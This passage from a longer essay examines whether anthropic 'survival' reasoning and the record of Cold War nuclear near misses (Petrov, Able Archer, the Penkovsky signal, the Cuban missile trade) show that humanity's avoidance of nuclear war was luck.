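2. *The barking dog.* Jacob's dog gets excited by heads and barks at each one with probability 1 − Q. This time it never barks. Once Jacob knows how many heads there were, the chance of silence is Q multiplied by itself that many times, whatever the bias of the coin. The silence tells him nothing more, and he should believe what he believed in the first case.
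3. *The Martian.* Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies the Earth. Eruptions take the place of heads, and a fatal eruption takes the place of a bark. She learns that eruptions came before a fraction f of generations and that none was fatal. She should conclude that P is close to f.
4. *Jack.* He has the same record in front of him as Jill. She could have discovered a fatal eruption on Earth and he could not, but they can share everything they know about the history of both planets, including that Jack and Jill exist. All that Jack knows and Jill doesn't is "I am Jack". That is no more likely at one rate of eruptions than at another, so he should agree with her.

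Thomas expects most resistance to the third step. Eruptions affect how many people will ever live, which coin flips normally don't, and this difference matters on some theories of how people should reason about their own place in the world. He replies that in ordinary situations people should match their beliefs to the known chances, and that it would be odd if reasoning about a coin depended on how many people the flip would cause to exist.

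The factor of 5.5 is arithmetically correct, but it is the answer to a different question. Suppose Jack's record covers only 11 generations and contains one eruption, and that each eruption has a 90% chance of ending all life. He wants to compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 per generation with the hypothesis that it is 1 in 2.

Life had a 39% chance of lasting 11 generations at the lower eruption rate and a 0.14% chance at the higher rate, so its survival favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1. Given that life survived, the chance of a single eruption is 10% at the lower rate and 39% at the higher rate, which favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. This is because most histories with more eruptions would have ended, so the survivors of a violent planet tend to have had a quiet past. Together, survival and the single eruption favour the lower rate by 72 to 1.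 A coin that lands heads once in 11 flips favours a 1-in-11 chance of heads over a fair coin by the same ratio.

Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues considered the second effect but left out the first, a mistake he calls base-rate neglect. A negative test is good evidence that a patient is healthy, but a patient who was almost certainly ill beforehand may still be ill. Similarly, a quiet record may suggest that the true rate is higher than the recorded one, but only after we account for our long survival, which makes a high rate very unlikely. He finds a similar omission in Tegmark and Bostrom's method. If they had simply used the fact that nothing had destroyed this part of the universe in 13.7 billion years, they would have got a minimum of 4.5 billion years between sterilising events instead of 2.5 billion.

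The anthropic shadow is often likened to survivorship bias, and Thomas explains why the comparison can mislead. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none had a fatal heart attack before 100 has learned nothing about the diet. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on that diet at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a great deal. Which example the Cold War resembles depends on how many histories there are. If there is only one, it resembles the second, because nobody chose this planet for having survived. People were already living on it in 1949, and it then survived the Cold War.

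### Did anyone find a hole in the argument?

Thomas's paper persuaded many of the people who had been using the idea. Rose (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that shares the paper's title, gave a better than 80% chance of ending up in full agreement with it. Most of the objections in the discussion underneath were about whether the result depends on a particular theory of observers. Two theories dominate the subject:

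- Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from some pool of observers, such as everyone who ever lives.
- Under the *self-indication assumption*, you also give extra weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Scott Alexander asked whether Thomas was implicitly relying on the second assumption. Another commenter, Trammell, showed that he wasn't. In Trammell's simplest case, the world lasts at most two periods, with one observer in each. The risk of extinction after the first period is either 50% or zero, and the two are initially equally likely. An observer in the second period should give the dangerous hypothesis a probability of one third under either assumption. Ordinary updating, as after a day without rain, also gives one third. A person would stay at one half only if they imagined being assigned first to a period and then to a world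 with somebody alive in it. Trammell didn't think anyone had ever defended that rule.

Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the agreement no longer holds if there is more than one planet. In his example, with two planets and possible risks of 50% and 10%, the self-sampling assumption leaves the more dangerous hypothesis with a probability of 38.5%. The self-indication assumption leaves it at 35.7%, the same as ordinary updating. The gap is small, and it shrinks if the pool contains many people whose existence doesn't depend on the catastrophe. Trammell attributed the remaining gap to the doomsday argument, an older and much disputed argument that humanity's history will probably be short because we would be unlikely to find ourselves so early in a long one. Finnveden found this convincing. He thought a real shadow might still appear if the pool included only people at one particular stage of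 a civilisation's development, but he called that a wild choice.

Will Howard objected that survivors should ignore their record when making decisions. In his example, a game master draws balls from a jar, and a red ball means extinction. After many rounds, the surviving player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of extinction. Every player who gets that far has seen no red balls, so they will all judge the jar safe and choose another draw, even if a fifth of the balls are red. Howard withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Players with dangerous jars do make the wrong choice, but few of them survive long enough to face it, and a player who knows only that he has survived probably has a safe jar.

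Alexander ended up with a narrower position than the original one. He accepted that the shadow doesn't follow just from the fact that the dead can't observe anything. But he thought it might hold if there are many inhabited planets and one accepts some strange choices about which observers to count. He regarded that kind of strangeness as unavoidable in working on these problems.

The fullest defence of the anthropic shadow is Turchin's *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), published two years before Thomas's paper. It argues that dangerous planets may be so numerous that most observers live on them anyway. Turchin imagines 10,000 planets that each have a 1% chance of surviving and 10 that are perfectly safe. About 100 of the dangerous planets and all 10 of the safe ones survive, so a random observer probably lives on a dangerous planet. That is true, but it doesn't show that survival is uninformative.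 Survival cuts the odds that a planet is dangerous from 1,000:1 to 10:1. The observer is still right to worry because dangerous planets were so common to begin with, and ordinary updating gives the same answer.

### Nuclear war would have left survivors

A fatal eruption in Thomas's model leaves no survivors, so the selection effect is stronger there than for most nuclear wars. The 2013 blog post *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* made this point with a demon that kills people whenever a coin lands tails. If the demon kills everyone, nobody will ever see tails. If it kills only some people, tails will be underrepresented among the memories of the living, but only by the ratio between the populations left after tails and after heads. For nuclear war, the effect depends on how many people would be alive now if there had been a war, compared with how many are. That differs from the death toll, because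 a world that lost half of its roughly 3 billion people in 1962 might have recovered much of the loss by 2026.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the Cold War as a whole carried a 10% chance of nuclear war (about 0.25% a year) or an 80% chance (nearly 4% a year). The chance of avoiding nuclear war was 90% on the safer hypothesis and 20% on the dangerous one. Ordinary updating on the fact that no nuclear war happened lowers the probability of the dangerous hypothesis from 50% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%.

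Now suppose that there are many parallel histories of the Cold War, that a war would have halved today's population, and that the person reasons as if picked at random from everyone alive today in all of them. If each peaceful history has one unit of population, each history with a war has half a unit. On the safer hypothesis, 90 of every 100 histories are peaceful and 10 have a war, so 90 of the 95 units of population, or 95%, look back on peace. On the dangerous hypothesis, 20 histories are peaceful and 80 have a war, so only 20 of the 60 units, or 33%, look back on peace. The probability of the dangerous hypothesis is now 33 ÷ (33 + 95), or 26%.

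If war would have killed everyone, then everyone alive looks back on peace under either hypothesis. Peace is therefore not evidence for one hypothesis over the other, and the probability stays at 50%.

The pool of observers also matters. Suppose it includes people who lived before any war could have happened, and whose number is therefore the same on both hypotheses. The more of them there are, the closer the answer comes to ordinary updating:

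| How the person reasons | War halves today's population | War kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating on a single history | 18% | 18% |
| Many histories, self-indication assumption | 18% | 18% |
| Many histories, random pick from people alive today | 26% | 50% |
| The same, but the pool also includes as many earlier people as live in a peaceful present | 21% | 26% |
| The same, with ten times as many earlier people | 19% | 19% |

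The 18% answer has the most support. Thomas reaches it by matching belief to chance, and Armstrong's argument and the self-indication assumption also lead to it. Armstrong later withdrew the general theory of observers that he gave in the second half of his post, and concluded that such puzzles have to be settled by asking how people should act.

The 50% answer assumes that many histories exist, that a nuclear war would kill everyone, and that only people living in the present belong in the pool. One commenter on Armstrong's post defended a similar answer, arguing that quantum mechanics may imply that every possible history happens. If so, some version of each person was certain to survive, and surviving shows only that the risk was below 100%. Turchin gives a reason to restrict the pool to the present. He would count only people able to think about anthropic reasoning, who have existed for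 about 50 years. He adds that a nuclear war would destroy the big universities and prevent the internet from appearing, so for his purposes a war that left billions alive could still count as extinction.

That restriction is hard to justify. A historian in a half-ruined world could notice that there had been a nuclear war without having read any philosophy, and noticing the war is what matters here. Turchin himself treats survival as evidence. He considers typical waiting times for nuclear war of 10, 100 and 1,000 years, and argues that people are unlikely to find themselves 75 years into the nuclear age if the typical wait is 10. Ordinary updating gives the same result, since 75 years without nuclear war would then have a chance of about half a per cent. For the longer waits, ordinary updating slightly favours 1,000 years over 100. Turchin prefers 100 only because he would otherwise find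 it surprising to be alive so early, which is the doomsday argument again.

Smaller nuclear wars provide a check that hardly depends on any of these assumptions. A single bomb on a city, or an exchange of a few weapons at sea, would have left almost everyone alive. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that avoiding a fatal asteroid proves nothing, but he still counted the shortage of large, survivable impacts as strong evidence that fatal ones are rare. He exempted nuclear weapons because he thought they don't come in less-than-lethal forms, and another commenter objected that lesser nuclear disasters are possible, which probably settles the nuclear case as well. There have been no small nuclear wars since 1945, and almost no selection effect can explain that. Their absence is only indirect evidence about an all-out war, though, because a first use at any scale might have been very likely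 to escalate.

### Why did George VI have only five siblings?

Some people explain the absence of nuclear war by a selection effect. *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold*, a post on the forum LessWrong, begins with a Facebook thread in which someone asked why the war never happened. The most popular answer was that people are more likely to find themselves in a world without nuclear war. The post compares this to asking why King George VI had only five siblings and answering that nobody could know he had five in a world where he had six. If that counts as an explanation, the same reasoning explains every known fact.

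Commenters replied that the two cases differ because a nuclear war, unlike an extra prince, changes how many people are around to ask questions. That is a fair answer about probabilities, but someone who asks why there was no nuclear war usually wants to know what prevented it and whether it would do so again. The post compares this person to a man soaked by a sprinkler who demands to know why he is wet. He wants to know who turned it on, and being told that he wouldn't be asking if he were dry doesn't answer that.

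The post also cites the first two world wars as a problem for the idea that selection explains the absence of a third. Those wars killed tens of millions of people and set whole economies back, so a selection effect strong enough to hide every serious setback should have hidden them too.

One commenter there argued that the explanation of an event shouldn't depend on who is asking. A Martian historian who wondered how humans had avoided blowing up the Earth couldn't explain it by his own existence, because he would exist either way. He would have to look at the missiles, the orders and the people who received them.

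## Do the near misses show that survival was luck?

Researchers who have studied the near misses disagree about how close the world came to nuclear war. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, examined 13 incidents for Chatham House, a London research institute, and concluded that the world had been lucky. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that luck was not the reason nuclear war was avoided.

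### Two surveys of the record

Lewis and colleagues chose incidents in which somebody considered using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. They therefore excluded accidents with the weapons themselves, as well as the Berlin crisis of 1961, in which they thought the two sides were hedging against each other, not misreading each other. Ten of the 13 incidents date from before the Soviet Union dissolved, and four of those took place during or just after the Cuban missile crisis. The later three are a Russian false alarm in 1995 and two crises between India and Pakistan.

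*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report, draws on declassified documents, interviews and testimony, and warns that people responsible for mistakes have reasons to keep quiet. Its main finding is that nuclear weapons are more likely to be used by mistake than people had assumed, though it doesn't estimate the probability. It considers the risk high because the consequences would be so terrible. It also finds that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions by using their own judgement, often ignoring the rules to do so.

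Tertrais reviewed a wider range of cases from 1945 onwards, covering both technical incidents and events that others had called nuclear crises. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible, prudent and careful. He described the incidents as ranging from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

You can't work out how often an alarm becomes dangerous from a list of incidents chosen because they were close. A broader list like Tertrais's works only if it is reasonably complete, which it may not be. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, said on a 2022 Columbia University podcast that the known cases come mostly from American and British sources, with a few from France. He thinks they probably understate the number and seriousness of close calls.

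According to both surveys, nuclear weapons went unused because people were careful. Tertrais concludes from this that the incidents weren't close to nuclear use, whereas Lewis and colleagues count an incident as close if only one person's care prevented it. They disagree about whether someone else in the same position would have done the same.

One of the Chatham House cases could support either view. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked the prime minister, Golda Meir, to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration, a show of force short of an attack. She refused. The story rests on the testimony of two Israelis, one of whom told it in an interview 35 years later. Lewis and colleagues count it as a case of near use. Someone who shares Tertrais's view could cite it as evidence of prudence, because the government worked as it should when the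 prime minister turned down a minister's proposal.

### How far did the false alarms get?

A near miss is evidence that a hazard arose, and also that some barrier stopped it. People who mention only the hazard make the Cold War look more dangerous than the incident warrants, and people who mention only the barrier make it look safer. It helps to ask how far each alarm got and what was left to stop it. Five of the incidents that Lewis and colleagues describe were false signs of an attack:

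| Date | False sign of attack | How far it got | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | A coded telephone signal from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West | The head of British intelligence in Moscow told nobody; a CIA officer told his superiors | The British officer guessed that the Soviets had arrested Penkovsky; the Americans made further checks |
| November 1979 | A training tape running in the American warning system | American air defence headquarters | Separate radars showed no missiles |
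| June 1980 | A faulty computer chip that reported 2,200 missiles | The national security adviser, a minute before he was due to tell the president | Other warning systems had seen nothing |
| September 1983 | Soviet satellite data showing five American missiles | The duty officer | He judged the alarm false |
| January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile on Russian radar | President Yeltsin, with his nuclear briefcase | Officers tracked the rocket until they could see that it would miss Russia |

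The 1983 alarm is the most famous of the five, but the first person who could stop it did, so it provides almost no evidence of how the people above him would have behaved. The 1995 alarm reached the last safeguard, which stopped it.

The Penkovsky signal comes close to being an experiment, because two officials received the same warning and handled it differently. Gervase Cowell, the British officer, should have passed it to London and Washington but didn't. His American counterpart passed it on, and his superiors checked it instead of treating it as proof. If Cowell alone had received the signal, people might now say he saved the world by breaking the rules.

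Some details are unreliable. Lewis and colleagues date the story of the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to 1980 in one chapter and 1979 in another. The alarms in those two years had different causes, and confusing them makes it harder to tell which check worked.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering another man's shift as duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles and rated the warning reliable. Petrov's instructions were to tell his superiors at once, so that the leadership would have time to retaliate.

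He doubted the warning because Soviet planners expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and because the system couldn't make out the missiles' trails. He reported a false alarm without being certain, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later explained that sunlight reflected from American territory could, at certain angles, register on the satellite as a launch.

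If Petrov had reported an attack, a Soviet launch would still have required his superiors and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to believe the report, and Andropov to retaliate without waiting for more evidence. Lewis and colleagues concede that someone higher up might have reached Petrov's conclusion. They would also have seen that the number of missiles was oddly small.

That number was also a reason not to hurry, since five Minutemen could have destroyed only a small part of the Soviet arsenal. But a larger attack can follow a few missiles. In 1995 Russian officers worried that the single Norwegian rocket might be meant to blind their radars before a bigger attack.

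The shortage of time is the most worrying part of the story. Lewis and colleagues say that Soviet leaders would have had eight to ten minutes to retaliate, less than the 15 to 20 minutes it took to establish that the alarm was false. Leaders who felt bound by that deadline would have had to decide before the evidence arrived, though leaders willing to absorb five missiles could have waited.

The leaders were tense. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. But Soviet officers were used to false alarms. Valery Yarynich, a former senior officer in Soviet nuclear command, said they happened often because the technology was unreliable. Frequent false alarms create more chances for disaster, but they also make people less likely to trust the warning system.

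Some invented numbers show how much depends on these judgements. Suppose that if Petrov had reported an attack, there was a 50% chance that his superiors would have believed him, then a 20% chance that Andropov would have, and then a 20% chance that Andropov would have retaliated at once. The chance of a Soviet launch would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. If the three figures were 80%, 50% and 50% instead, it would be 20%. The historical record isn't good enough to choose confidently between these estimates.

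Both results assume that Petrov reported an attack. To estimate how dangerous the alarm was before he decided, we would also have to multiply by the chance that whoever was on duty would have reported one. That chance may have been high. Lewis and colleagues think Petrov's scientific background let him analyse the data in a way that ordinary operators could not, and he was on duty only because he was filling in. So luck did affect whether this alarm went further, but whether it made the difference between peace and war depends on the later steps.

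### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983, began six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, and people disagree about whether there was a scare at all. Staff at headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons to halt a Soviet advance in Europe. The exercise followed much larger manoeuvres with real troops.

Two years earlier the Soviet leadership had launched Operation RYAN, an intelligence programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Soviet leaders worried, among other things, that NATO might use an exercise as cover. The autumn's manoeuvres gave them many reasons for concern, including an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers under radio silence, moves to wartime headquarters and new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, was uneasy about how such a realistic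 drill would look to Moscow. According to Lewis and colleagues, officials kept Reagan out of the exercise because of such concerns, although historians dispute whether he was ever meant to take part.

During the exercise, Moscow cabled its intelligence officers in London that American bases had gone on alert, which was untrue. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raised their own alert level. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, told them how worried Moscow was.

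American intelligence agencies at first played this down. In a formal estimate in 1984, they stated that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders with access to secret files, reviewed the evidence and disagreed. In its report, declassified in 2015, the board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It thought the earlier analysts had been too sure of what Soviet leaders believed.

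The board drew attention to a decision by Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe. After he learned that Soviet aircraft had gone on alert, his commander asked whether American forces should do the same. Perroots advised against it because he thought there was too little evidence. The board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", since nobody had told him that Moscow might fear an attack. An American alert could have looked to Soviet officers like the preparations they had orders to watch for.

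Several historians doubt that there was a war scare. Simon Miles argued this in a 2020 article, "The War Scare That Wasn't", using the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries. He found that Operation RYAN was nowhere near ready for use in November 1983, and that the Soviet side watched the exercise calmly. Lewis and colleagues had already quoted General Andrian Danilevich, then on the Soviet General Staff, as saying that nobody there believed a strike was imminent. Another Soviet general, Ivan Yesin, recalled that he knew it was an exercise but could not completely rule out an attack. On 9 November Rainer Rupp, an East German spy, reported that NATO was not preparing to strike.

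The board and its critics used different kinds of evidence. American intelligence could see what Soviet aircraft were doing but knew little about what Soviet leaders thought. The Warsaw Pact archives reveal more about what officials thought, though many of the most important papers in Moscow are still closed. The Soviet alert is consistent with both accounts, because a cautious military might ready some aircraft while a rival rehearses nuclear war nearby, even if nobody expects an attack. Able Archer was probably further from war than its reputation suggests. The danger the board identified was mostly that American forces might go on alert in response and the Soviets might react to that, but Perroots did not raise the American alert level.

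### Ten chances of one in four

Even if we can't settle any single case, we can check whether our judgements of the cases are consistent. On her podcast in December 2021, Julia Galef told the philosopher Toby Ord that she would have put the chance of nuclear war at perhaps 25% for many of the near misses. She noticed that if those estimates were right, it would be very surprising for so many near misses to have passed without a war, and this made her doubt her ability to judge them.

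If ten near misses each carried an independent 25% chance of war, the chance of getting through all ten without war would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The table gives the same calculation for other probabilities of war, and for all 49 events that Tertrais reviewed.

| Chance of war in each event | Chance of no war in 10 events | Chance of no war in 49 events |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | less than one in a million |
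| 10% | 35% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% |

Ord agreed that if the method gives such large totals, it may be flawed. He added that hardly anyone had written about how to assign probabilities to past events whose outcomes we already know.

A 6% chance is low but not miraculous, about the same as the chance of tossing four heads in a row. Survival is still evidence against the 25% figure. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that each near miss carried a 25%, a 5% or a 1% chance of war. After ten near misses without a war, she should assign these possibilities probabilities of about 4%, 38% and 58%. Her average estimate of the chance of war in each near miss falls from about 10% to 3.4%.

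The right-hand column is less comforting for anyone who agrees with Tertrais. If each of 49 independent events carried a 1% chance of nuclear war, the chance of at least one war was 39%, even though 1% sounds like a "very distant" danger. To conclude that the whole record was safe, you need to believe that the typical incident carried a risk well below 1%, and nobody can tell 1% from 0.1% in a single historical episode.

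The assumption that near misses are independent may also be wrong, because several often belong to one period of tension. Of the ten Cold War incidents that Lewis and colleagues list, four come from the autumn of 1962 and two from the autumn of 1983. If we treat each cluster as a single event, we have six events, and the chance of surviving them all, with a 25% risk from each, rises to 18%.

The near misses may also have ended without war for a shared reason. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes one school of thought, which holds that nuclear weapons are so destructive that they suppress the temptation to escalate in every crisis. If that is right, the same fear restrained everyone. Suppose it was equally likely that leaders were all careful, and would never start a nuclear war, or all careless, and would start one in half of all near misses. Before anything happens, each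 near miss carries a 25% chance of war, as Galef thought. But the chance of surviving all ten is about 50%, because careful leaders survive every time.

This would make her 25% estimate compatible with the peace, but she couldn't keep using it for later near misses. After ten near misses without a war, it is almost certain that the leaders are careful, and the chance that the next one leads to war falls to about 1 in 2,000. That is reassuring only while the same kind of people are in charge.

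An observation selection effect is unlikely to explain much of the mismatch, since most nuclear wars would have left many survivors.

### If there were many more near misses

Pelopidas's point about hidden cases doesn't necessarily mean that the Cold War was more dangerous than we know. We already know that none of these cases led to nuclear war, so each one that comes to light is both another hazard and another occasion when something prevented war.

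Suppose someone has no idea how dangerous a near miss is, and so starts like Laplace, treating every chance of war from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n near misses without a war, the chance of getting through another n is

(n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1).

With ten near misses, the chance of getting through ten more without nuclear war is 11/21, so a second Cold War with as many near misses as the first would have a 48% chance of ending in one. If historians then found another 90 near misses in the first Cold War, the fraction would become 101/201 and the chance of war would be 50%. Both percentages are high because of Laplace's starting point, but multiplying the number of near misses by ten hardly changes the result.

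The answer does change if we have separate evidence of how dangerous each near miss was. If a close study of the procedures showed that each carried a 2% risk of war, the chance of war would be 18% across ten near misses and 87% across 100. The count alone is a poor guide to the risk, even when used in a statistical model. In a chapter on assessing the risk of nuclear war, Scouras calls the history of close calls an essential foundation but adds that no single method is enough.

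### Normal accidents and high reliability

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. He tested them on the American nuclear forces to judge how dependable the barriers were.

*High-reliability theory* came from studies of organisations with very good safety records, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Its supporters think that an organisation can run a hazardous system almost without accidents if it meets four conditions:

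- Its leaders put safety first.
- It has backups for equipment and people that may fail.
- It trains staff so well that they can make sound decisions on the spot.
- It learns from its mistakes.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his *normal accident theory* that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next and leaves no time to step in. Warning systems linked to missiles that can be launched within minutes have both features.

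The absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to favour the first theory, so Sagan looked at failures that had not led to war. He found a long series of dangerous ones, which the organisations involved often played down instead of learning from. On the whole, he thought the record fitted Perrow's theory better.

His most striking example is a backup measure that created a new danger. The United States kept a bomber in the air near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, partly so that the crew could report whether the base was still there if communications failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar station, commanders in the United States might have lost contact with Thule in a way that looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

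Backups can also fail together. In August 2007 an American crew flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing that the warheads were real. Three groups should have checked the missiles before the flight, and none did so properly. If each group missed such an error one time in a hundred, independently of the others, all three would miss it only once in a million flights.

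Both Perrow and supporters of high reliability can cite the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as evidence. The American warning centre changed its rules after the first, but a different fault caused another within seven months, which seems to fit Perrow's view that new failures will keep appearing. Supporters of high reliability can answer that the backup worked both times, because staff compared the alarm with other sensors and found that no attack was coming.

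Neither theory gives a rate, so "inevitable in the long run" is compatible with 42 years of peace and with 400. But normal accident theory does give a reason to doubt that past repairs will prevent the next failure. Lewis and colleagues add a related idea from the sociologist John Downer, who describes *epistemic accidents*, which happen because engineers relied on an assumption that was reasonable at the time but false. The Soviet satellite that registered sunlight as missiles seems a good example, because its designers couldn't fix that error until they knew it was possible.

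### What does it mean to call the outcome luck?

People who say the world was lucky seldom explain what they mean. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, defines the absence of an unwanted nuclear explosion as luck to the extent that control doesn't explain it. Either the outcome had nothing to do with the measures meant to prevent disaster, or it came about because those measures failed. CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, a summary of his research for the European Union, lists technical failures and broken protocols among the things that averted catastrophe.

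Pelopidas wants to correct the habit of looking only at the outcome and crediting whoever was supposed to be in control. He argued earlier in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger. If officials treat every false alarm that ended well as proof that the system works, they won't repair it.

On this definition, luck explains some near misses but not others. Petrov's case counts as luck because his superiors had told him to report an alarm and he didn't. Cowell's case counts too. But in 1979, 1980 and 1995, officers compared sources or kept watching until they had an answer, which is how a warning system is supposed to work. Another objection is that human judgement is part of the system of control. Armed forces select and train their officers, and they keep people in the chain partly because machines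 make mistakes. This objection fits Perroots and Meir better than Petrov, because they had the authority to say no.

A more serious problem for the luck argument is that an outcome can be uncontrolled without being unlikely. A man who crosses a quiet country road with his eyes shut can't avoid the traffic, but he will almost certainly reach the other side. To show that he was likely to be hit, we would need to know how much traffic there was. To show that disaster was likely in Petrov's case, we would need to know what the Soviet leadership would have done, which we can't infer from the definition.

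Bad luck can also cause a near miss. An unusual alignment of the sun and a satellite set off the 1983 alarm. Anyone who counts Petrov's presence on duty as good luck should also count that alignment as bad luck, and then ask how often such coincidences would occur if history ran again.

It is no easier to show that deterrence explains survival. Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* points out that scholars have studied millions of pages of documents and still disagree about what caused the First World War, so nobody should claim to know why a thermonuclear war never happened. Pelopidas allows deterrence some credit. In the CORDIS summary, he says that the world avoided unwanted explosions "also thanks to luck", and he criticizes the belief that deterrence worked perfectly.

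Luck and deterrence can both help explain the same decision. Arms Control Wonk (2019), a blog on nuclear policy, argues that deterrence theory can't explain what Petrov did, and credits a sense of human connectedness instead. But one of the reasons Petrov gave was that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles. That would be a foolish way to attack a country able to destroy you in return, and Petrov knew that the Americans knew it. Chance partly explains why a man who reasoned this way was watching the screen, but deterrence gave him a reason to disbelieve what he saw.

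## How are past crises remembered, and how does memory change the lesson?

Nobody judging the dangers of the Cold War in 1985 could take account of Petrov's false alarm, because the Soviet Union had kept it secret. People can draw lessons only from the past they know about, and what they know changes as governments open files and witnesses talk. The Cuban missile crisis is the clearest example. The public has known since 28 October 1962 how it ended, but historians have revised their explanation of that ending several times.

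On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed launch sites in Cuba for Soviet nuclear missiles that could reach much of the United States. President Kennedy spent a week in secret discussion with a group of advisers known as the ExComm, and then announced a naval blockade of the island. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would remove the missiles, and Kennedy promised in return not to invade Cuba.

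### Kennedy's finest hour

In the first accounts of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy weighed his options coolly, chose a blockade over an air strike, and stood firm until the Soviets backed down. The historian Barton Bernstein calls this the "finest hour" interpretation in the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, and says it prevailed for about 25 years. Its main authors had worked for Kennedy. Bernstein (1980), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, lists books by the Kennedy aides Arthur Schlesinger and Theodore Sorensen, the State Department official Roger Hilsman, and the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, whose memoir *Thirteen Days* came out in 1969.

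Schlesinger thought the Cuban missile crisis had given the world "a sense of American determination and responsibility in the use of power". Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, reportedly said afterwards that there was no longer any such thing as strategy, only crisis management. But by the mid-1980s, according to the *CWIHP Bulletin* (2012), a journal of Cold War history, he had come to challenge the whole notion of crisis management.

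There were dissenters from the start. The writer Richard Walton argued in a 1972 chapter, *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, that Kennedy had gone to the brink of nuclear war irresponsibly and needlessly. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had wanted an air strike, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck" in his 1969 review of Robert Kennedy's memoir. The luck argument is therefore as old as the memoirs, though Acheson meant that a weak policy had happened to work and wasn't thinking of accidents or false alarms.

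The survival argument depends on something like the "finest hour" version. If skill and firmness ended the crisis, later leaders can learn to do the same.

### The missile trade

On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also withdraw its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey, as long as Moscow never presented this as part of a bargain. Only nine American officials knew of the deal, according to an article reposted by Portside, and they did not include Vice-President Lyndon Johnson, who would soon be making decisions about Vietnam.

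Kennedy began to cover up the missile trade within hours of Khrushchev's announcement. He telephoned the three living former presidents and misled them about how the crisis had ended, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that obtains and publishes secret documents. He refused to put the trade in writing and arranged a magazine attack on Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, who had advised him to make such a trade. Portside (2022) carried the Archive's account of the private letters that revealed this. When the Air Force dismantled the Jupiters in April 1963, its leaders still didn't know about the agreement, according to the National Security Archive (2023).

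The secret missile trade came to light in stages. In *Thirteen Days* Robert Kennedy said he had told Dobrynin that the missiles would be removed, but he denied that this was a deal. In 1987 Dean Rusk, the former secretary of state, revealed that the president had also prepared a fallback plan in which Andrew Cordier of Columbia University would, if necessary, get the United Nations to propose the trade publicly. According to the National Security Archive, the surviving American officials fully acknowledged the deal only in 1989, after Dobrynin had described it. Sorensen, who had edited *Thirteen Days* after Robert Kennedy's death, then admitted that he had cut the explicit deal from the book.

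Knowing about the trade makes the crisis look safer. Both leaders preferred a bargain to a war, and if Khrushchev had held out for a public trade, Kennedy might well have agreed. But the false version, in which Kennedy won by refusing to give anything up, was dangerous for the next crisis, because a leader who believed it might refuse a concession that would prevent a war.

### What the ExComm tapes added

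Kennedy secretly recorded many of the ExComm's meetings, and the public learned of the recordings in 1973. A transcript of the 27 October discussions appeared in 1987, and a full edition of the crisis recordings followed in 1997.

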